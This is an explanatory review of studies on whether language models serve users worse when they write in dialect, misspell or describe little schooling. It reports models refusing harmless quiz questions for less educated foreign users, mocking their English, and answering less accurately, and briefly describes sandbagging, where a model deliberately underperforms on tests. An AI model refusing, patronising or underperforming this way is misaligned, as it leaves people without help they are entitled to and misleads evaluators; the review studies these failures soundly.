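# Do language models give worse help to users who write like poor people?

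## What is being asked and how it is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reply to requests written in ordinary language, and their replies depend on how a request is worded as well as what it asks for. Researchers have tested whether a person who writes in a stigmatised dialect, misspells words, or mentions having little money or schooling gets worse help than someone who asks for the same thing in standard professional English. They are interested in socioeconomic status, a person's position by income, education and occupation, but few of their tests vary poverty itself. Most vary something that people associate with poverty, so what the results show about poor users depends heavily on how accurate that association is.

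One tenant might type "My landlord has kept my deposit and won't tell me why. What can I do?" and another might type "landlord kep my deposit an wont tell me why wat can i do". Both messages contain the same facts and the same question, so a good reply to one would be a good reply to the other.

### What would count as worse help

The model might give the tenant who misspells words a wrong answer, such as a deadline for returning deposits that isn't in the law. This loss of accuracy is the easiest outcome to score, because a researcher can check the reply against a known answer. The model might instead refuse to help, perhaps only advising the tenant to see a lawyer. It might answer correctly but condescend, treating the tenant as less able than the request suggests, by mocking the spelling or explaining what a landlord is. Finally, it might answer accurately, willingly and politely but leave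 out help that it gives the other tenant, such as mentioning the small claims court or offering to draft the letter.

These outcomes don't always occur together, and two of them are hard to judge. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that refusing to answer is a failure in a customer service bot but may be correct in a tutoring bot whose makers told it not to give answers away. Thinness is even harder to judge, because models adapt their replies to the user. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a test of non-native English, found that people who wrote with a less varied vocabulary tended to get replies that did the same. A reply in shorter words may suit the tenant very well, but one that leaves out the paragraph on the small claims court does not, and a researcher who measures only reading level can't tell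 them apart.

All of this is usually called quality-of-service harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Fairlearn software package for checking AI systems for unfairness, defines it as a system working less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds no opportunity or resource. The definition is about effects on people, not causes or intent, so one can show that a model serves some users badly without showing that it is "prejudiced". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to chatbots and traces much of the harm to training data that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

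An earlier survey of the research, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), lists three forms that such harm takes for the user: a feeling of alienation, extra labour, and loss of the service or its benefits. A test that scores a single reply misses the extra labour, such as the time and effort a tenant spends rewriting a question in better English after getting a useless first reply, even if the second reply is good.

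### Stated and written cues

A model can infer a user's economic position only from the text. A stated cue is something the user says outright, such as "I left school at 14" or "my family has a low income". A written cue is a signal in how the user writes, through dialect, spelling, grammar or vocabulary. The misspelled deposit question contains only a written cue. To study stated cues, experimenters often put a short biography of the user before a question, while for written cues they rewrite the question itself.

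The two kinds of cue, stated identity and dialect, produce different behaviour. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that telling two models the user was Black raised refusals, while an instruction in African American English, a rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak, brought refusals close to zero.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, studied this on a much larger scale, sending 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, to ask for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with someone from that group, or by rewriting the question in African American English. For every prompt, they measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue,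 and then correlated these shifts. Names and explicit labels for the same group shifted answers in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.84. The correlation between dialect and the other cues was only about 0.49. The Black and White versions of the same type of cue correlated at about 0.98, so the choice of cue mattered more than the choice of group. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues implied a gap in favour of Black users and others a gap against them.

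The figure for dialect may be low partly because dialect changed the wording of the question itself, while the other cues came before an unchanged question. Even so, a finding about one cue is weak evidence about another. A sentence about low income and a string of spelling mistakes both make a human reader think of poverty, but that seems to be little reason to expect them to have the same effect on a model.

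### The paired test and its baselines

The main method in this research is the paired test. An experimenter writes many requests in two versions that differ only in the cue, sends both versions to a model, and compares the replies. Harvey and colleagues give an example from Amazon's shopping assistant. On the product page for a jacket, the assistant answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with the care instructions, but it answered the African American English version, "this here jacket machine washable?", with links to other jackets.

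The comparison is fair only if the two versions mean the same thing. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to test models for dialect bias. It pairs tweets in African American English with "translations" into Standard American English, the variety used in US schools and professional writing. The translators had instructions to write out acronyms, fix punctuation and delete emoticons. Many also removed swear words, although they were supposed to leave most of them in, and in over 10% of cases the original contained more swearing than its translation. Models tend to answer toxic text with toxic text, so a harsher response to the dialect version might come mostly from the swearing or the informality rather than the dialect. Typos can also change the meaning. If a typo turns "can't" into "can", the model is answering a different question, and a different answer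 isn't evidence of unfairness.

A chatbot can also give different replies to the same message, because the model normally picks each word partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens in medical decisions. They ran sixteen invented patient cases through a model ten times each, changing nothing, and compared every run of a case with every other. Decisions such as whether to admit the patient differed in 8.7% of these comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero removed the variation in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial server still varied.

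So a paired test has to measure how often replies differ when the cue stays the same. Subtracting that rate from the rate at which the two versions differ does not give the size of the effect, as *Instability Floors* shows. Suppose a model refuses the standard version of a request with probability *p* and the misspelled version with probability *q*. Two runs of the standard version will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the misspelled version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each version will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which equals the average of the two repeat-run rates plus (*q* − *p*)². Subtracting that average therefore leaves the square of the difference in refusal rates rather than the difference itself.

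Because the gap in refusal rates is squared, even a large gap can add little to the difference rate. Suppose the model refuses the well-spelled deposit question 20% of the time and the misspelled one 30% of the time. Repeat runs differ 32% of the time for the first wording and 42% for the second, an average of 37%. The two wordings differ from each other 38% of the time, so a ten-point rise in refusals, which most people would call serious, has added only one point. The rise shows up clearly only in the direction of the differences. Out of 100 pairs, about 24 have a refusal for the misspelled version alone and 14 for the standard version alone. A difference rate within the noise therefore doesn't prove that the model is fair, and a good test counts the differences in each direction.

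Accounting for a model's own inconsistency can change how biased it appears. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade the work of call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its judgement in 5.41% of cases when the cue changed, against a baseline of 1.33% for its own inconsistency. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%. Most of DeepSeek-R1's changes would probably have happened anyway, though without the baselines it would look twice as biased as Claude 4 Sonnet. Among the earlier audits they compared, Bellibatlu and colleagues found none that reported such a baseline for each decision beside its results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) also reports the noise level alongside its estimates.

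Repeat runs don't show how much a reply would change with any rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. In a further analysis of two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded run-to-run noise, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when the researchers compared them with harmless paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. Matching that share matters because larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one question, answers changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered a twentieth of the text and in 14% when it altered three fifths. A dialect rewrite or a large number of typos alters much of the text, so a fair comparison needs paraphrases that alter a similar amount.

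This seems less damaging for tests of spelling and dialect than for tests of gender. Experimenters swap "he" for "she" to measure the effect of gender, and if any small edit has the same effect, they have learned nothing about gender in particular. A person who misspells, however, reaches the model only through that spelling, so the tenant who misspells still gets the wrong deadline even if unusual wording of every kind lowers accuracy. The paraphrase baseline can help show whether the model responds to the sort of person the text suggests or is just sensitive to wording. Yang and colleagues also concede that their paraphrases may sometimes change the meaning, which makes the test strict, so an effect that fails it may still be real.

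### How people of different status write to chatbots

None of these experiments shows how poor people write to chatbots. The best direct evidence comes from *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025), which surveyed 1,000 people and collected 6,482 prompts they said they had sent to chatbots. It recruited native English speakers, nearly all living in the United States or Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

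Status can't be observed directly, and Fairlearn notes that researchers commonly use household income to stand in for it. Bassignana and colleagues instead used the MacArthur ladder, which measures where people feel they stand. Participants saw a picture of a ten-rung ladder, with the worst off at the bottom and the best off at the top, and chose their own rung. The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. They acknowledge as a weakness that people compare themselves with their neighbours and tend to place themselves near the middle, but they argue that perceived standing shapes behaviour in its own right.

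People on the lower rungs used chatbots less often. When they did, they leaned towards brainstorming, general knowledge and plain conversation, while the middle and upper groups did more writing, editing, coding and data analysis. Subjects overlapped, but the framing differed. On money, someone in the low group asked about "the best way to reduce my debt" and someone in the upper group asked "how long should I invest for?" The differences in language were smaller:

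| | Low | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of words (1 abstract, 5 concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting, "please" or thanks | 6.34% | 5.08% | 4.29% |
| Prompts with technical jargon | 3.32% | 4.16% | 4.94% |

The upper group writes shorter prompts than the low group and uses more abstract vocabulary. Both differences are statistically significant, though the gap in abstractness is only 0.09 on a scale from one to five. The differences in greetings and jargon are not significant, even though the paper's abstract presents "hello" and "thank you" as a mark of lower status. Bassignana and colleagues suspect that upper-status people write shorter prompts because they have more words to choose from. However, they found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity, which they attribute to the narrow range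 of language that prompts allow.

They also trained a simple program to guess a writer's group from the words in a prompt. It scored 39 on a scale where 100 is perfect sorting, while always guessing the most common group would score 25. So a single prompt reveals only a little about the writer's group. A study of social media posts also found only a small difference. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Reddit posts from forums about poverty and frugal living with posts from forums about pastimes such as golf and sailing. A standard readability formula put the lower-status posts at US school grade 7.04 and the upper-status posts at 7.18. The researchers inferred status from the forum, so even this small gap may partly reflect differences in subject.

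Compared with these findings, the cues in most experiments look exaggerated. *The AI Gap* didn't measure spelling or dialect, but the prompts it prints give some indication of how people in each group write. A participant in the low group asked "What are some WFH jobs that require no experience or degrees" in standard English. A middle-group participant wanted a plan for an "agrucultural based business", and an upper-group participant asked about "the current crypto market trend". Many poor people write standard English, and plenty of well-off people type badly when they're in a hurry or on a phone.

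Dialect, non-native English, typos and poverty overlap but are not the same thing. Tonneau and colleagues note that not all speakers of African American English are Black and that not all Black people speak it. Speaking it does not reliably indicate income either. A foreign surgeon may drop articles in English without being poor. The survey included only native speakers, so it provides no data on people who are both poor and new to the language. Typos can come from weak schooling, but also from dyslexia or a cracked screen. A test with misspelled requests therefore measures the help given to people who misspell. How much the results apply to poor people in particular depends on how many of them misspell, and how badly, compared with everyone else.

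The survey can't close that gap, partly because paid online participants are likely to be more at ease with technology than the public, and partly because it collected prompts without scoring the replies. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) cites earlier work in which less educated users reported worse experiences when they asked ChatGPT about contested issues such as climate change. But those users may have asked different questions or expected different things, so their reports don't establish that they got worse replies. A paired test can separate these explanations because it keeps the question the same. However, it also removes one of the clearer differences the survey found, that people of different status ask for different things. Tests with real users' conversations include that difference, but researchers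 then have to work out how much of any gap comes from the question and how much from the person asking.

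## Quiz questions asked by users with stated education and English level

The idea that a language model might give weaker answers to people who seem uneducated goes back to 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues placed profiles of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, a quiz on common misconceptions. Accuracy fell for the "uneducated" users, according to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of ways AI systems mislead people. Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, which ordinarily means underperforming on purpose. The survey suggests instead that models may be copying a pattern in their training text, where badly written questions often get worse answers.

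Researchers now usually use "sandbagging" to mean a model deliberately hiding its abilities, which has nothing to do with the user's education. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines it as a model strategically understating its abilities when that may be in its interests. In one of its examples, a model did worse on a test after researchers told it they wouldn't deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise describes a model hiding what it can do from the people testing whether it is dangerous.

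Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026) that the 2022 experiment used a single quiz and no publicly available model, and didn't report how the models scored without a profile. Without that baseline, a gap between the two groups could mean that the "uneducated" profile lowered accuracy or that the "educated" one raised it.

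Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT set out to fill these gaps. They first posted their study in 2024 and presented it in January 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The results are older than the conference date suggests, because all three models they tested come from early 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

### Sharon, Anika, Jimmy and Alexei

The researchers put a short first-person biography before each of 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They also ran every question without a biography, and they ran everything four times. The questions were multiple choice. In a standing instruction, the researchers told the model to reply with only one of the choices, and they deliberately didn't say what to make of the biography. They marked each reply as correct, incorrect or, if it endorsed none of the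 choices, refused.

The main set of biographies described four users. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai, writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, whittling and fixing old cars. Alexei comes from a small Russian village without much of a school, speaks English "but not fancy", and also likes fishing and old cars. The researchers adapted Sharon's biography from Perez and colleagues. They generated the other three in the same style by asking GPT-4 for a biography of someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and added that the person "speaks poor English" for Anika and Alexei.

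None of the four users claims to be poor. Jimmy and Alexei both describe their lives as simple, and a human reader will probably picture a low income, but the stated cue is their schooling. Their writing is a second cue, since Jimmy's biography is in rural dialect and Alexei's is in broken English. The quiz question that follows is worded the same for every user, so Jimmy, who writes that his "talkin' ain't always proper", then asks in textbook English which clade has the amniotic egg as a shared ancestral character.

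On TruthfulQA, all three models scored lower for the two less educated users, Jimmy and Alexei, than with no biography. They also scored lower for the two non-native speakers. For GPT-4 and Llama, the drop for less educated users was significant only on the 437 questions that TruthfulQA classes as adversarial, which target weaknesses in models' truthfulness. On SciQ, only Claude clearly did worse for both less educated users. Llama's drop was weakly significant for Alexei and not significant for Jimmy, and GPT-4's slight drops were not significant for either. MIT News' *Study*, the university's announcement, describes significant drops across all three models and both quizzes, which is more than the results for these four biographies support.

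### Separating education from the rest of the biography

Sharon and Jimmy differ in their work, hobbies, region and way of writing as well as in education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote a second set, with one pair of users from the United States and one from Iran. The two people in a pair had the same hobbies and interests and wrote in very similar language, but one was highly educated and the other wasn't. The percentages of correct answers were:

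| | No biography | Educated American | Less educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
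| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

The most striking result in the study is Claude's fall on SciQ from 95.6% to 69.3% with the less educated Iranian's biography. Neither less education nor being Iranian had much effect alone, since Claude lost about four points with the less educated American and less than one with the educated Iranian. The gap between the two Americans was roughly two and a half points on each quiz, while the gap between the two Iranians was 25.5 points on SciQ and 11 on TruthfulQA. This is quite good evidence that Claude 3 Opus served one sort of less educated foreigner badly, but much weaker evidence about people with little schooling in general.

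GPT-4's largest change from its score with no biography was about two points, and none of its differences was significant. Llama lost 21 points on SciQ with the educated American biography and scored almost seven points higher with the less educated American one. On TruthfulQA, it scored higher with every biography than with none. Llama did score lower on SciQ with the less educated Iranian biography than with the educated one, but less education can't be the main reason its scores changed here.

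The researchers used a third set of biographies to compare countries. For educated users, they took real biographies of doctoral students from university websites and changed the names and institutions to create one man and one woman from each of the United States, Iran and China. They found no suitable real biographies of less educated people, so they had GPT-4 adapt a biography for each country and edited the results. The two versions for each country differed only in the name.

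GPT-4's accuracy on SciQ did fall with the less educated biographies in this set, from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%, which means six or seven wrong answers in a hundred instead of four. Claude's fell to about 80% for the Iranians, 84% for the Chinese users and 92% for the Americans, so the drop for less educated foreigners wasn't limited to a single biography. But its size depended a great deal on the wording, since Claude had scored more than ten points lower for the less educated Iranian in the matched pairs than for the two Iranians here.

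Llama's scores varied even more, and they depended more on the choice of biography than on the education level it was meant to represent. With the real biographies of educated Americans, Llama scored 89.1% and 90.2% on SciQ, slightly above its score with no biography, but the educated American's biography in the matched pairs had lowered its score to 67.4%. Among the less educated Americans, Jimmy's biography caused no significant fall, but the other three lowered Llama's score to about 75%.

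The study's significance tests can't detect this problem, because they compare scores over questions. A thousand answers to one biography show precisely how a model treats that biography, but a claim about less educated Iranians requires many biographies of such people. The study has three, two of which are identical except for the first name. Even changing the name had an effect. On TruthfulQA, Claude scored 75.8% for the educated Iranian man and 72.3% for the woman with the identical biography, a bigger gap than the one between the educated and less educated Americans in the matched pairs.

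### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions that came with no user biography. It refused 3.77% of questions from educated foreigners and 3.01% from less educated Americans. GPT-4 hardly ever refused, and Llama refused most often when there was no biography. So the refusal gap appeared in only one model and for one combination of traits, although the paper's abstract attributes such behaviour to state-of-the-art models in general.

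Many of these refusals look like safety rules applied where they weren't needed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues list the topics on which Claude refused less educated users from Iran or Russia, including nuclear power, weapons, drugs, reproductive anatomy, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001. One SciQ question asks what type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. With no biography, Claude answered that nuclear bombs do and explained why. With the less educated Russian's biography, it declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Nationality presumably played a part, but it can't be the only trigger, since Claude rarely refused educated foreigners.

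Refusals lower the accuracy figures as much as wrong answers do, because the researchers divided correct answers by all questions asked. The paper doesn't report how much of Claude's 26-point loss for the less educated Iranian came from refusals, but its averages allow a rough guess. Across the five less educated foreign biographies with published scores, all Iranian or Chinese, Claude lost about 11 points on average over the two quizzes. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners, a group that also includes Alexei, was about 7 points above the rate with no biography. If the two averages are comparable, refusals could account for up to two thirds of the average loss. Claude's accuracy for less educated Americans fell by three to four points, entirely because it gave them more wrong answers.

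Someone whom Claude refuses knows they have no answer and can look elsewhere, while someone given a wrong answer may act on it. The loss for American users, though small, may therefore be the more worrying kind.

The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for educated users and for the other two models. This is the most quoted figure about tone. The paper's sentence can be read as a share of all replies, but MIT News makes clear that it is a share of refusals. If the share was the same for foreigners and Americans, Claude refused condescendingly on about 5% of all questions from less educated foreigners and a little over 1% of those from less educated Americans.

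The longer version of the study that Poole-Dayan and colleagues posted in 2024 includes seven examples of condescending replies, and at least three contain the right answer. One correctly tells Alexei that "Bar graph is right answer". Either the coders also looked at replies that weren't refusals, or they counted some correct replies as refusals because Claude hadn't picked a choice in the expected form. In the second case, Claude's true accuracy for these users was somewhat higher than the paper reports.

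### Acting the part

Several of the mocking replies suggest another explanation, which is that Claude took the user's biography as a part to play. When asked how to invest to be sure of beating inflation, Claude began with a stage direction between asterisks saying that it was speaking in simple, broken English, and then wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." When asked about the amniotic egg, it replied that "this ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair and wood whittlin'".

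The prompt is a first-person biography followed by a question, and nothing marks the biography as a description of the user. People often begin prompts by giving a model a character to adopt, so a model trained on many such prompts could easily read Jimmy's introduction as a character to play. If so, some of the lost accuracy reflects Claude's guess at how Jimmy would do in a science quiz rather than worse help for Jimmy.

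Not every example fits this explanation. In the reply about the bar graph, Claude imitates Alexei's English but also addresses him by name and calls him "my friend", so it apparently understood that he was the user. A person who introduces himself and gets a reply that imitates his grammar mistakes has a fair complaint whatever the cause. But the cause affects how well the result applies to ordinary use, because a model that understood the biography as information about the user might not behave this way.

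Other researchers have seen the same confusion. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put short descriptions of the asker before factual questions, then studied 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was right. In 35 of them, or under 2%, the model had taken on the asker's identity. One answered a question about a European river by saying that, as an orthodontist, it knew only about dentistry. These descriptions were plain phrases such as "an orthodontist who provides shadowing opportunities", and the models were also told that they were objective question-answering assistants. The confusion is probably more likely with Jimmy's and Alexei's biographies, which have strong voices and came with no such instruction.

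Mismatches between the question and the person asking it were a far more common problem. The model remarked on one in 565 of the 2,000 cases, and in 206 it refused to answer because of it. For example, it wouldn't tell a professional swimmer who invented the hovercraft. Claude 3 Opus similarly told a user from a Russian village that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with fishing or folk music. Unlike Alexei's life in the village, Sharon's science background suits a science quiz.

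This rival explanation doesn't depend on the user's education. When given a random user description, such as an aspiring shipbroker, Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller relative of Claude 3 Opus, fell from 87.6% to 60.0% on a set of trivia questions. Claude 3 Opus fell about as far for the less educated Iranian, yet aspiring shipbrokers aren't especially disadvantaged. A mismatch between interests and questions can't explain everything, because the less educated American in the matched pairs had the same hobbies as the educated one and still did slightly worse with Claude. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test less educated users whose interests suit the questions and educated users whose interests don't.

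Poole-Dayan and colleagues defend their set-up by pointing to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user and uses them in later conversations. This is reasonable, but a memory feature would presumably present those facts as notes about the user, separate from the question. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested profiles held in memory and found that they significantly changed the performance of 11 of 15 models, nearly always for the worse. So odd prompts alone don't explain the effect of user information. However, its tasks were about understanding emotions, where it is less obvious that the user's circumstances should make no difference.

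### Are the biographies caricatures?

Jimmy and Alexei read like caricatures, and they look nothing like the prompts that Bassignana and colleagues printed from people of low perceived status. A model that reacts to "fishin' in the creek" and "book learning not my strong" may be reacting to a stereotype that hardly any real user matches. If so, the measured gap overstates the one that people with little schooling face.

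In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues cited earlier work showing that language models exaggerate when they imitate people. They acknowledged that their own biographies had this problem and that it "may exaggerate results". The 2026 version still mentions the risk, but adds that the researchers compared results for human-written and generated biographies and found no systematic differences.

The reply doesn't answer the objection. The only human-written biographies were those of doctoral students, and a three-sentence summary of a student's research interests isn't a caricature. A language model wrote the biographies of all the less educated users, with some editing by hand, so the study has no human-written biography of someone like Jimmy or Alexei for comparison. The claim of "no systematic differences" is also hard to reconcile with Llama's SciQ scores for educated Americans, which were about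 90% with the real biographies and 67% with the generated one.

The real biographies do support one finding, that Claude scored lower on SciQ for the educated Iranians (92.9% and 91.3%) than for the educated Americans (about 95%). This gap concerns nationality rather than schooling, though language errors may also contribute to it. The researchers kept the biographies' original grammar and typos, and the Iranian biography they print begins by introducing "an PhD student", while the American one has no such error.

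### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest thing to a replication dates from June 2024, the month the study first appeared. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested several well-known claims about prompting, including sandbagging as Perez and colleagues had described it. They put "very educated" and "very uneducated" biographies before 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks and tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either kind of biography, which was not significant, and was 0.1% higher for "uneducated" users than for "educated" ones.

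Their example of a poorly educated user is Leroy Jackson from Memphis, who left school after third grade and likes barbecue and blues, so the biographies were no less stereotyped. Llama 3 8B called itself "a simple fella from Memphis" and then answered correctly, so imitating the user evidently doesn't have to make a model less accurate. The prompt may have helped, because it began by telling the model to solve a task and put "Answer this question" between the biography and the question. The models could also reason at length before answering, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues told models to give only one of the choices.

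The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vaugrante and colleagues varied education but not country of origin, and both example biographies they print are American. For less educated Americans, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found only small losses in Claude and mostly smaller ones in GPT-4. With 750 tasks per model, chance could also hide a three-point fall in any one model. The null result is evidence against a large, general penalty for low education, but it doesn't rule out the large loss for less educated foreigners, which Vaugrante and colleagues didn't test.

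Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Poole-Dayan experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. The recent *Lost in Translation* varies how fluently the user writes instead of using biographies. The study by Akpinar and colleagues comes closest because it includes two 2025 models, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Adding an unrelated description lowered their scores by three to four points on biomedical questions and by less than one point on trivia, so their scores changed much less than Claude 3 Sonnet's. However, those descriptions had nothing to do with education.

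Akpinar and colleagues also varied the asker's apparent reading level, but only with three Claude models from 2024. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.8% for advanced readers and 31.0% for basic ones. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same for both, at 52.2% and 51.1%, but on graduate-level science questions it still scored 53.8% for advanced readers and 48.5% for basic ones. In some cases the models steered basic readers towards simpler material and missed the correct answer as a result. The paper's printed example of a basic reader is "a young student", so a model may have been simplifying its answers for a child rather than for an adult who left school early.

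All these scores come from models instructed to act as an objective question-answering assistant. Akpinar and colleagues added this instruction after a trial in which it made answers steadier. Without it, an unrelated description shifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of short factual questions by 22% of its value. With it, the shift was only 0.3%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the instruction reduced the shift from 89% to 58%, which is still very large. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave their models no comparable instruction, so their results may not hold for a chatbot that has one.

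The available evidence on models in use in late 2026 is about political questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) placed user biographies before such questions and found that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. In two older Llama models, refusal rates varied by only 2 to 6 percentage points with the user's education, age or gender, and by 8 to 17 points with ideology or race. Some current models therefore still refuse a fair number of questions that follow a biography, though a chatbot may have good reason to stay out of a political argument that it doesn't have when a villager asks when ovulation occurs.

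## Dialect, condescension and refusals

Jimmy and Alexei introduced themselves in dialect or broken English and then asked their questions in textbook English. Most real users say little about themselves, so a model can only make inferences about them from how they write. The results of studies that changed the writing itself seem to conflict. Models have linked African American English with laziness and crime, and native speakers of several kinds of English have found ChatGPT's replies condescending. Yet one model refused requests far less often when users wrote in dialect than when they stated their race.

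None of these studies used writing meant to signal poverty, but people do associate African American English with being working class. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. They judged the speaker to be more working class, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English than when it was in Standard American English. A model trained on text by people who make these associations might well learn them.

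### What models associate with a writer

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the "matched guise" experiment, which sociolinguists have used since about 1960. People listen to recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same speaker, and rate the character of the speaker in each one. Any difference in the ratings should come from the way of speaking.

The version for language models, matched guise probing, starts with a pair of texts. One might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the other "I am so happy". The researchers insert each text into a phrase such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and record the probability that the model gives to particular next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Neither prompt mentions race. For each adjective *x*, they then average over all *n* pairs:

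*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ *P*(*x* after the dialect text) / *P*(*x* after the standard text) ]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more strongly with the dialect. If the model assigns "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect text and 1% after the standard text, that pair adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. A pair with the probabilities swapped subtracts the same amount, so random differences cancel out, leaving any consistent difference.

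The researchers used 2,019 pairs of tweets and 2,000 unpaired tweets. They tested twelve models. Ten were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were already several years old, and the newest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English: suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the prompt contained no dialect but said the person was Black, GPT-4's top five were nearly the opposite: passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant.

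Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about speakers of the dialect are more negative than any researchers have recorded among people, including in 1933. The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because the people in the earlier studies were describing a named group, while the models were responding to samples of writing, such as tweets.

The models also associated writers of the dialect a little less with jobs in general. The average score for an occupation was −0.046, or a probability about 4% lower. The jobs they linked least to the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree, while those they linked most included cook, soldier and guard.

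The most quoted results come from hypothetical trials. The researchers told the models that a person was accused of an unspecified crime and gave a tweet as the defendant's only statement. They compared the probability the model gave each outcome with the probability it gave when there was no statement, and counted the outcome that was higher after this adjustment. By this measure, the models favoured conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in Standard American English. When the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, they favoured death over life for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the Standard American English ones. The models consistently favoured harsher outcomes more often for African American English, but the percentages don't measure how often a model would convict someone if asked.

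All of this measures how a model judges a writer. A tweet about bad dreams contains no request, so the model has no help to give or withhold. Matched guise probing is directly relevant when a landlord pastes a tenant's message into a chatbot and asks whether the sender is likely to be reliable. It is much less relevant when the tenant asks the same chatbot how to recover a deposit, since a model could associate the message with a suspicious person and still give the correct deadline. Harvey and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a model's associations from auditing a chatbot's service, and they did the latter with Amazon's shopping assistant.

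### Were the tweets a fair comparison?

The 2,019 pairs come from the dataset whose "translations" Harvey and colleagues found to be tidier and less profane than the originals. The originals were selected because a statistical model rated them at least 99.9% likely to be African American English, and crowdworkers with no training in linguistics rewrote them. Some of the originals contain hardly any dialect. One that Harvey and colleagues print is ordinary informal English apart from "ppl" for "people", and its translation mostly spells things out. Another is a blunt message telling someone to stop playing games so early in the morning, and its translation ends "I would request you that you stop". If a model rates the writer of that original as ruder than the writer of the translation, most people would too, and dialect may not be the reason.

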